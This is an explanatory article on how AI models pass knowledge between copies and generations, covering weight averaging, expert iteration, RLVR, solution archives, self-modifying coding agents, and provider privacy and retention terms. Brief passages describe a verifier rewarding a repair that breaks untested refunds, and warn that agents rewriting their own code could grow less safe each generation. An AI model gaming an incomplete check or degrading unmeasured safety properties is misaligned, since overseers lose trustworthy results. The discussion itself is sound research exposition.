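In each round, a participant trained on about 12 million tokens. The model's vocabulary has 262,208 tokens, so identifying one takes about 18 bits, and the whole text would fit into about 210 million bits. The compressed update was about 16 billion bits, 74 times the size of the text. An uncompressed update would have been about 2.3 trillion bits, more than 10,000 times the size of the text.

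The participant computed its update from the text and from weights that everyone already had, so the update can't contain more new information than the text does, however many bits it takes to send. Sending the text would have used much less bandwidth, but each recipient would then have had to repeat the training.

The 100-bit figure for a sentence is also a poor measure of its value, which depends on what the reader already knows. One sentence about the payment library could save another agent hours of work because that agent already understands payments, software and error messages.

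### One discovery among a thousand copies

Suppose a company trained 1,000 copies on different sessions, and only one copy learned about the payment defect. If learning this moved one of its weights from 0 to 1, and that weight stayed at 0 in the other 999 copies, averaging the copies equally would set it to 0.001. A change that small would probably have about a thousandth of the effect on the model's behaviour.

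Repeated training can make up for this. In the next round, the same copy could train on its session again and move the weight back to 1, which would bring the average to about 0.002. The table shows how long the shared weight would take to get halfway to 1 if the other copies' training never affected it.

| Copies that learned about the defect | Rounds needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 69 |
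| 100 in 1,000 | 7 |
| All of them | 1 |

At Covenant's pace of about 21 minutes per round, 693 rounds would take ten days. If training in the other 999 copies returned the weight to 0 every round, it would never get past 0.001.

The company could instead give the copy with the discovery more weight. To have as much influence as all the others combined, it would need to count 999 times as much as any one of them. The usual rules would give little weight to a copy that made an important discovery in one short session. Federated averaging weights each copy by the number of examples it trained on, and Decoupled DiLoCo favours workers that process more text overall and more per step.

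Covenant's system tries to measure how useful an update is. A program called a validator applies updates from some participants and checks how much each one improves the model's predictions on small samples of text. Few of those samples would mention the payment library, so an update that taught the model about the defect would probably not stand out. The system also rescales updates so that no participant can dominate the average with an unusually large one. This protects the model from mistakes and sabotage, but it would also prevent a participant with a rare discovery from giving it more weight by sending a larger update.

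## Self-play and expert iteration: learning within one lineage

Averaging the weights of a thousand copies almost erases a discovery that only one of them made. A developer can avoid this when a program can check whether each attempt at a task succeeded. Training can then favour the successful attempts, so three good answers aren't outweighed by 61 bad ones.

Expert iteration turns this idea into a loop. A model combined with a slow search finds better answers than the model alone. Training teaches the model to give those answers without searching, and the search starts again from the improved model. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, calling the search the expert and the model its apprentice.

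The researchers tested expert iteration on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The expert was a search that ran 10,000 simulated games before each move. After training on 400,000 of the expert's moves, the network could play without search and won 87 of 162 games against the expert. The researchers then used the network to guide a new search, which beat the original search in 97% of games. The guided search ran at half the speed, but an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original.

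Many machines can search at the same time because each search result takes up less than a kilobyte, far less than a weight update in federated averaging.

### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero, whose chess concepts researchers later taught to grandmasters, learned in this way. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the loop:

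1. A network with random weights looks at a position. It gives each move a probability and predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A search runs 800 simulations from that position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions or that it has rarely tried.
3. The program counts how often the simulations chose each move, turns the counts into probabilities and uses them to pick a move.
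4. It plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the result.
5. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's probabilities closer to the search's, and its prediction closer to the actual result.
6. New games use the new weights.

For one position, the loss is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σₐ *π*ₐ log *p*ₐ,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *z* is the result and *v* the predicted result, while *π*ₐ and *p*ₐ are the search's and the network's probabilities for move *a*. The second part is the same as the loss in distillation, with the search as the teacher.

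Suppose a position offers three moves:

| Move | Network's probability | Simulations | Search's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 200 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 560 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 40 | 0.05 |

If the network gives move A a higher probability than move B, but the search finds that B leads to better positions, training raises B's probability. The next search then spends more of its simulations on B and can look further ahead there.

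AlphaZero's chess run used 5,000 specialised chips to play 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second. The copies playing these games all took their weights from one network, which trained on the results. After four hours, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program. When training ended, it played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games and drawing 72, though it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

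### What the weights keep

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, shows how much of a player's strength ends up in the weights. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured its strength on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points higher should win about 75% of games. The network scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, slightly less than the 2015 program that beat the European champion. Much of its strength therefore came from search, which it had to do afresh in every game. Search finds strong moves in one position but, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out, learns nothing that applies to other positions.

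After each move, AlphaGo Zero kept the part of the search that followed from the move it had played and discarded the rest. For training, it stored only the position, the search's probabilities and the result of the game. It trained on only the latest 500,000 games, and a three-day run produced 4.9 million, so by the end of the run, anything it had learned from the first day's games remained only if it was still in the weights.

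AlphaGo Zero stopped using some of its early knowledge. It favoured a weak corner move after 10 hours of training and a common professional sequence after 47 hours, but later preferred a variation of its own. Silver and colleagues saw no catastrophic forgetting during training, though a curve of overall strength might not show the loss of a rarely useful skill.

AlphaGo Zero also had a safeguard against getting worse. A new checkpoint could generate training games only after winning more than 55% of a 400-game match against the best earlier one. AlphaZero dropped this test and always generated games with the latest weights.

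### Sampling and checking answers

With a language model, the slow search can be as simple as trying the same problem many times. A verifier, such as an answer key or a set of software tests, then picks out the successes. If the model succeeds on 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 64 is

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%.

On average, about three attempts succeed, which gives training something to keep. The chance falls quickly on harder problems.

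| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 64 |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 96% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 0 | 0 |

Each attempt can run as a separate instance, so training on the attempts also passes knowledge between instances. Suppose 64 instances try a practice task based on the missing orders. If three of them repair the code, training makes every later copy more likely to do what those three did.

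In *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the loop, the model made only one ordinary attempt at each problem per round. The researchers gave GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, ten questions with worked reasoning, and the model then wrote reasoning and answers for thousands more. A program kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on it and repeated the process.

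This loop eventually stalls because problems the model can't solve add nothing to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each problem it had failed and asked it to reason towards that answer. They removed this hint before training. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the final model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

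Each round of training started again from the original GPT-J rather than the latest version. A generation passed on what it had learned only through the reasoning it had written, not through its weights.

The verifier checked only final answers. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a model with bad reasoning would still be right a fifth of the time, and that reasoning would enter the training data. Training of this kind can also harm things the filter doesn't measure. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that such training often makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether its answer is right.

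Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the more recent version. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward. RLVR usually makes wrong answers less likely, whereas STaR ignores them. It still needs some successful attempts to start from. When training compares each attempt with its group's average, as Cursor's did for Composer 2, every attempt in a group of 64 failed attempts equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

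### Models that set their own problems

STaR and RLVR need problems, which people usually provide. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model both writes the problems and solves them. Each problem is about a short program. The solver has to predict the program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from several examples of its inputs and outputs.

The model looks at some earlier problems and proposes a new program and input. The system runs the program on that input to get the correct output. It rejects code that doesn't run, is unsafe or gives different outputs for the same input. It adds valid problems to a collection, and the model draws examples from that collection for later proposals.

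The collection can therefore build on itself as the solver improves, much as AlphaZero always faced an opponent of its own strength. But only problems in a fairly narrow range of difficulty are useful, since the solver learns little from those it always or never solves. The model also learns from the computer only what programs do, so it could practise for years without discovering the defect in the payment library unless somebody installed that library there.

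### New ability or better reliability

AlphaZero learned to do things that its random starting network could not. But a language model has already learned much in pretraining, so rewards may just make it use that knowledge more reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Models trained with RLVR did better than their base models on one attempt, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved around 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

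An invented example with two problems shows how both results can be true:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests. For maths, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found that the base models had usually solved them properly. The trained models gave less varied answers, but making their output more random didn't close the gap. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, made the student better than its base model at every number of attempts. A teacher can supply reasoning that the student would never have produced itself, and that a verifier therefore could never have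 rewarded.

Yue and colleagues tested small open models with fairly short training, and left open whether more training would change the result. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites other studies in which pass@*k* rose substantially, and argues that models gain new abilities by combining steps they have learned to do well. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, it solves the 20-step problem 12% of the time. The base model arguably had the ability already, but it succeeded too rarely to be of practical use.

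Some later research has tracked individual problems to find changes that average scores hide. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that during training, a model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve others. Chance may explain part of the gain. A model that solves a problem once in 300 attempts on average has a 43% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model might also have solved some of these problems in another 256 attempts. Stronger evidence of a real gain is that training only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

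Researchers have also looked for new abilities inside the models, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were near zero early in training and active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. The two papers examined different things, so both may be right.

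*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two camps. Models mostly adapt by relying on features they already have, which improves performance on easy problems much more than on hard ones. Learning hard problems can add ability, but the model then forgets some easy ones. The gain shows up in pass@*k* on unfamiliar kinds of task, where the model forgets little, but forgetting hides it on heavily trained subjects.

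RLVR therefore probably adds some ability, though ordinary training mostly improves reliability. The choice of problems seems to matter a great deal. Losing the ability to solve some problems matters too, because many attempts and a verifier are worth using on problems that a model rarely solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes this point and recommends that developers report which problems a model can no longer solve, as well as its final score. Its evidence covers one family of models and two maths benchmarks.

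### Whether the loop is cumulative culture

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe their program as "accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge" in a few days. It rediscovered that knowledge rather than learning it from people, but its training loop meets Mesoudi and Thornton's core conditions fairly well. A search finds a better move, the next version of the network learns it and plays better, and the cycle repeats. The Hex experiment had a rough equivalent of the pigeon study's control. Given about the same time per move, a search that inherited a trained network did far better than one that started with nothing, though this doesn't count the computation used to train the network.

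The loop also meets the stronger definition if each checkpoint counts as an individual, because the last checkpoint has knowledge that it could never have worked out alone. But one could equally call the whole run a single learner that practised for a very long time.

Either way, the knowledge passes down only one line. When DeepMind trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, it started again from random weights. The new run used search settings tuned with the earlier network, but had to learn Go again. But game records can carry knowledge from one line to another. In a separate experiment, Silver and colleagues trained four networks with different architectures on two million games from an earlier run.

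A single lineage also tends to lose variety. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's solutions to problems it had trained on became so alike that an outsider could identify those problems by sampling its answers. A human community has people who keep doing things differently, and one of their methods may prove useful later, but an AI lineage needs a deliberate way to keep different solutions.

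The loop also selects only for what the verifier checks. If no test covers refunds, a repair that fixes large payments but breaks refunds still earns a reward of 1. Another instance might trace the missing orders to the payment library but run out of time before repairing the code. Its reward is 0, so training makes its steps less likely, including the correct diagnosis.

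## Archives and populations of solutions

A lineage that trains only on its latest successes tends to lose its less common methods. Developers can preserve these methods in an archive, a store of working solutions that later attempts start from. Voyager's skill library kept programs because they worked, but an archive may also keep a program because it differs from the others, even if a better one exists.

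### Keeping a weaker solution

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe an algorithm called MAP-Elites that keeps the best solution of each kind. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features, which divide the possible solutions into the cells of a grid. For robot designs, the measure could be speed and the features height and weight. The algorithm then works as follows:

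1. A program generates some random solutions, measures them and puts each in its cell.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a slightly changed copy of the solution there.
3. It measures the copy's performance and features, which determine the copy's cell.
4. If that cell is empty or holds a worse solution, the copy goes in. Otherwise the program discards the copy.
5. It returns to the second step.

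Suppose a company wants a program that sorts test failures into real and spurious ones. The company chooses two features, the program's length and whether it reads earlier test runs. The grid shows the share of failures that each program sorts correctly.

| | Short program | Long program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads only the error message | 80% | 84% |
| Also looks at earlier runs | 65% | empty |

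The next copy is a long program that looks at earlier runs and scores 70%. A search that kept only the best program would discard it, but MAP-Elites keeps it because its cell was empty. A small later change might let this program recognise tests that have failed on and off for weeks, raising its score to 91%. The same change couldn't have improved the 84% program, which never looks at earlier runs.

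Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns in both halves of an eight-pixel image. With the same number of evaluations, it found a better top network than an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. They traced the ancestry of four networks and found that the lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid. Mouret and Clune call these experiments preliminary, but they cite another study in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did.

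The grid preserves only differences in the features the user chose. If the company had chosen length and running time, the 70% program might have shared a cell with a better program and been discarded.

### Copying the weights of better learners

Population-based training applies selection to networks while they are still learning. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained 10 to 80 networks side by side on the same task, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate. In one version, the algorithm replaces the weights and settings of a network ranked in the bottom 20% with those of a random network from the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, and the network continues training.

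The researchers compared this with training the same number of networks for the same length of time, with random settings and no copying. On 15 tasks in a 3D world, the best network's average score rose from 93% to 106% of human performance. On four Atari games, it rose from 147% to 181%. Better settings explain part of the gain. Copying weights also helps because when one network happens to learn something useful in a game, others receive it too. Copying only the weights helped somewhat, but copying and varying the settings as well worked best.

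Useful discoveries can spread much faster this way than by averaging. With 40 networks, each of the top eight passes its weights to an average of one of the bottom eight each round. If one network makes a discovery that keeps it and its copies at the top, the number of networks with the discovery goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 24, so more than half have it after five rounds. If the system instead averaged all 40 equally, and only one kept relearning the discovery, the shared weight would take 28 rounds to get halfway to the value that network learned.

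However, the discovery has to raise the network's score enough to rank it near the top. The receiving network also loses whatever it had learned itself, which might have included the beginnings of a better method. Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of ten or fewer networks could get stuck on a mediocre solution, while 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains.

The alternative is to copy the solutions that a learner produces.

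| | Copying weights | Copying solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it carries | Everything in the network, including skills nobody can describe | Only what the solution contains |
| Who can use it | Networks with the same design | Any model that can read it |
| Effect on the receiver | Replaces what it had learned | Leaves its weights unchanged |
| Combining two | Requires merging, which can damage both | A model can read both and write a third |

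### FunSearch

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, is an early example of a language model working with an archive of programs. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it on the cap set problem. The problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid on which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, without choosing three in a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. The maximum is four points in two dimensions, but nobody knows the maximum in eight dimensions, where the grid has 6,561 points.

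FunSearch looks for a short function that gives each point a priority. A fixed program adds points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line, and the size of the resulting set is the function's score. The archive consists of several separate populations, called islands:

1. The system picks an island and two programs from it, favouring those that are short and score well.
2. A language model sees both programs, the worse one first, and writes a third.
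3. An evaluator runs the new program. If it works, it goes into the same island with its score.
4. From time to time, the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

FunSearch never changes its language model's weights, so all its progress is stored in the archive. It found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, but only 4 of 140 runs found it, according to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

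The supplement also reports tests of versions with parts removed, on a related problem whose best possible score is 3,003. Each version had five runs and generated the same number of programs.

| Version | Runs that reached the best possible score |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| A single island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (always the original prompt) | 0 of 5 |

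With so few runs (five), two successes would both come from the full system 22% of the time by chance, even if the single-island version were equally good. The average scores also favoured the full system, and the evolving prompts made a particularly large difference. The language model mattered too, since a version that changed programs at random was still at least 240 short after more than 50 million programs.

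People can learn from the archive too. The researchers noticed that one of the programs treated certain groups of coordinates alike, so they restricted a later search to solutions with that symmetry. The restricted search solved the problem with the score of 3,003, which FunSearch had not solved without the restriction. The discovery carried over from one search to another because people could read it in a program, and they could hardly have found it by looking at a network's weights.

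### AlphaEvolve and its relatives

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a 2025 successor, uses the same basic loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how language models change some of the better programs in a population and an evaluator scores the results. It reports new mathematical constructions found this way. The archive can use islands or MAP-Elites, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among the practical uses.

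Others have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which also uses islands, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. With matched budgets, it beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is less informative because AlphaEvolve may have used more or less computing to get its results.

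### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The programs in FunSearch's archive solve a mathematical problem, while those in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive are coding agents, and an earlier agent creates each new one. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

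The archive starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes an improvement and makes it in its own code. The resulting agent goes into the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The underlying language model stays the same.

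After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had built tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file instead of the whole file. They had also learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

The researchers tested the contributions of self-modification and the archive separately. In one version, the original agent made all the changes, so the improved agents were never used to make further improvements. This version improved at first but soon levelled off. Another version had no archive, so each round had to start from the latest working agent, and one bad change made later improvements harder. The full system beat both versions on both benchmarks. On the way to its best SWE-bench agent, it twice built on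 an agent that had scored below its parent.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best agent by its score on the same tasks. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24 percentage points, compared with 16.5 points on the full benchmark. Making several attempts also takes more computing for each task, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra computing rather than a better method.

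Several successors change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its descendants as well as its own score, because an agent that programs well may be poor at improving itself. It also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while working on a task. Zhang and colleagues' original system couldn't change its rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, a 2026 system, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, with gains in more than one field.

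### Many generations against one long life

The experiments with shared notes did not compare a chain of new learners with a single learner given the same total amount of practice. Cook, Lu and colleagues made that comparison in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), using small networks trained by reinforcement learning. Their condition for cultural accumulation was that *G* generations with *T* steps of experience each should outperform a single learner with *G* × *T* steps.

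In one task, an agent on a small grid had to discover the right order in which to visit coloured goals, seeing only the squares in front of it. Each new agent could at first watch the best agent of the previous generation, but saw it less and less often and had to finish alone. Agents received no direct reward for imitation.

The researchers ran one version in which the agents' weights were fixed and each generation learned within its context, and another in which each generation trained a network from random weights. In both versions, generations did better than the single long-lived learner on the goal task and on a test of memorising digits. On the digits test, the second generation to learn in its weights already did better than a single learner trained for as long as five generations.

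Some of this advantage comes from starting afresh. A network trained for a long time can get stuck in behavior it learned early. Resetting part of a single network also improved its performance on the digits, although combining resets with generations worked better. A third task, finding short routes between cities, provides weaker evidence for learning in context. The agent meant to have a longer life hardly learned at all, so the researchers could compare generations only with a short-lived agent.

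On the digit task, a more accurate demonstrator was not always a better teacher. Agents trained with a very poor demonstrator never learned to use what others knew. Those trained with a very accurate one relied on it too much and didn't explore enough to improve on it later. Coding agents could develop a similar problem if a store of reliable notes discourages them from testing anything for themselves.

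### When sharing less works better

*Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues, 2022) studied which learners should share experience with each other. In its system, SAPIENS, ten learners each play a separate copy of a game about combining elements to make new ones. The learners send samples of their past moves and rewards to their neighbours, which train on them.

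In the task that best shows the effect, two lines of invention each lead to a mediocre result. The best result comes from combining intermediate products from both. The table shows how often at least one learner found that combination.

| Links between learners | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone shares with everyone | 0% |
| Ring, with two neighbours each | 20% |
| Small clusters with a few long links | 30% |
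| Pairs, with occasional visits to other groups | 65% |

When every learner shared with all the others, each got more varied experience, but the learners became more alike and tended to settle on the same mediocre result. Larger groups made this worse for fully connected learners but helped partly connected ones.

On this task, which had only one path to follow, the difference between the changing pairs and learners that shared nothing was not statistically significant. But when only one of ten paths led to the best result, the changing pairs beat every alternative, including no sharing.

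FunSearch's islands apply the same idea to programs written by a language model, and its tests without islands also support it, though with only five runs. For coding agents, the best arrangement probably depends on the kind of discovery. A company should share the payment defect with all its agents immediately. But if it wants them to find a new way of judging test failures, it might get better results by giving several groups separate stores and exchanging their best methods every few weeks.

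### How much knowledge accumulates

In a system that accumulates knowledge, later attempts should build on earlier ones, the result should be better than what a single run could find with the same amount of computing, and the gains should carry over to new problems.

Archives and generations meet the first criterion by design. The evidence on the second criterion is strongest for the small learners, because Jaderberg and colleagues compared populations of equal size and Cook and colleagues compared equal amounts of experience. FunSearch's tests were fair but small. AlphaEvolve's mathematical results show that its search works, but not how much the archive contributes. Zhang and colleagues' comparisons suggest that both the archive and self-modification help, but they don't show whether an agent that used the same amount of computing for extra attempts at each task would have done as well.

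Many of these systems do less well on the third criterion. A program that builds a large cap set is of little use elsewhere, and Cook and colleagues' agents passed on a sequence of digits or goals that applied to only one game. FunSearch, however, found rules for packing items into bins that also worked on problems twice as large as those in its search. These rules wasted about 0.4% of bins, compared with around 4% for two standard rules.

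The Darwin Gödel Machine provides the best evidence of transfer. The table shows how the best agent from the SWE-bench run performed when the researchers changed its model or its tasks.

| Model or tasks | Original agent | Evolved agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in the search (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| A newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| A different company's model, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
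| Polyglot instead of SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only to 24.5%. Still, unlike an adapter or a Cartridge, the tools were useful to a newer model without retraining. A company could carry such an archive from one model to the next, but building it is slow, since one SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

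Most of these systems also need an automatic score, because nobody could judge a million programs by hand. Choosing the score can take much of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark omits something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make an agent worse in that respect with every generation.

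The coding agent's skill with test failures would suit an archive fairly well. A company could collect old failures whose causes it knows and score programs or written instructions by how well they sort those failures. A search would help much less with the payment defect, because a score that rewarded agents for knowing about the defect would already have to include the discovery.

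## Privacy, contracts and data isolation between customers

A provider's contracts mostly forbid it from putting all its customers' session logs into one memory store or training run so that every instance can learn from them. If the coding agent finds the payment defect while working for one company, the finding is part of that company's confidential data, and the provider needs permission to use it for anyone else.

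### What providers may train on

Business customers get the strictest protection. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company "may not train models on Customer Content", which covers what a customer sends and what Claude writes in reply. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, by default the company doesn't train on data from its API (the service developers build on) or its business versions of ChatGPT. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, the company doesn't use paying customers' prompts and responses to improve its products.

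Consumers usually get a choice instead. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) required users of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether to allow training on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if they agree and 30 days if they don't. It won't use a deleted chat for future training, but deletion can't remove what an existing model has already learned from the chat. The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds an exception for conversations flagged for safety review, which Anthropic can use to help train the models its safeguards team uses.

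Google distinguishes between paid and unpaid use of the Gemini API. An earlier version of the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) let Google use prompts and responses from unpaid use to develop its products, including those for businesses, and let human reviewers read this data. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Google applied the rules for paid use to unpaid use too.

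| Data | May the provider train its general models on it? |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's API and business plans | Only if the customer opts in |
| Claude's API and business plans | Only if the customer opts in or sends feedback |
| Google's paid Gemini API | No |
| Google's unpaid Gemini API | Yes, outside the European countries above |
| Claude's consumer plans | If the user allows it or sends feedback |

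Under these rules, knowledge flows mainly from consumers to businesses. Businesses use models trained on consumers' sessions, but consumers benefit little from businesses' sessions. If a freelance programmer finds the payment defect while using a Claude Pro account with training switched on, the session log can go into the next model's training data, whereas the same log from a large company's account normally can't.

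### Feedback as an exception

When someone rates an answer with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to the business version of its *Is my data used for model training?*. It first removes the link to the user and customer. The stored conversation leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone has copied that content into the chat.

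An employee who clicks thumbs-down after the agent's third wrong guess about the missing orders could send Anthropic the whole session, including the eventual discovery. The company's administrators can switch the button off, which closes one of the few routes by which a discovery made under a business contract could reach the provider's training data.

Google also treats feedback separately from customer content. Its *Gemini Enterprise* terms for the Business edition classify feedback as "Service Data", along with billing history and performance measurements. The promise not to use customer content to improve products therefore doesn't clearly cover feedback.

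### Zero data retention

A provider can store logs without having the right to train on them. OpenAI, for example, normally keeps API prompts and responses for up to 30 days to investigate abuse. Customers with especially sensitive data can ask for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. This protects the data more strongly than a ban on training, because the provider would have no logs to train on if it later changed its policy.

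Zero-retention agreements don't cover features that need to store data, which at OpenAI include agents, uploaded files and searchable stores of text. This data stays until the customer deletes it. Even for eligible requests, OpenAI may hold an encrypted KV cache of the customer's text for up to 24 hours. It also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review them. Anthropic likewise keeps any file a customer uploads through its file service, even under a zero-retention agreement.

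Some misuse shows up only across many requests that each look harmless, so Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days for the models listed in its *Covered Models*, including Claude Fable 5 and its successors. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, this overrides earlier promises of zero retention. Eligible customers can keep zero retention for internal business uses of the Fable models while they wait for a new system. That system, announced in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, will keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls.

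OpenAI responded to the same problem with a system that Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that automatically looks for patterns across a customer's interactions and sends OpenAI only a category and a severity level, so its staff never see the text.

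Learning from deployment poses a similar problem, because agents in separate sessions may each run into the payment defect without seeing that it recurs. Software that can find misuse across private sessions could in principle also find bugs across them and report only the bug. Neither company proposes to use its safety system this way, and a useful bug report would have to reveal more than a category and severity level.

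### Limits on shared memory

Product design adds further barriers. Anthropic's memory stores can't be shared outside a customer's workspace, and neither can the stores that dreaming produces.

Both features store data by design, so customers generally can't use them with zero retention. Anthropic makes an exception for self-hosted Managed Agents, which run on the customer's own computers. But when customers use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic doesn't let self-hosted sessions attach memory stores.

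Neither feature is eligible for data covered by HIPAA, the American law that protects health records, and Anthropic lists no exception for self-hosted agents. A hospital's agents therefore can't use these stores to pass on lessons from patient records. The hospital could still build its own note system using services that Anthropic offers under a HIPAA agreement.

Anthropic keeps each direct customer's data separate. A software company that gives all its users one shared store has to keep their information apart itself. Anthropic lets developers permanently remove text from old versions of a note, for example after someone has saved a password or asked for personal details to be deleted.

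### Personal data and trade secrets

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Under the principle of purpose limitation in Article 5, they may collect it only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes.

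Suppose an online shop collects customers' addresses to deliver orders. If its coding agent reads some of them in a log while looking for missing orders, that use is still closely related to delivery. Using them to train a model that will serve other companies is a different purpose. It isn't automatically illegal, but someone would have to show that it was compatible with the original purpose or had its own legal basis.

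The provider usually can't make that decision alone. Under the GDPR, the shop is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. The provider is a processor, which may act only on the controller's documented instructions. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* refers to the company's role as a processor for commercial customers.

The sentence "the payment library drops large requests" isn't personal data, so the GDPR doesn't restrict it. But the log that contains it may also contain many names and addresses, in which case the GDPR applies to processing the log to extract the sentence.

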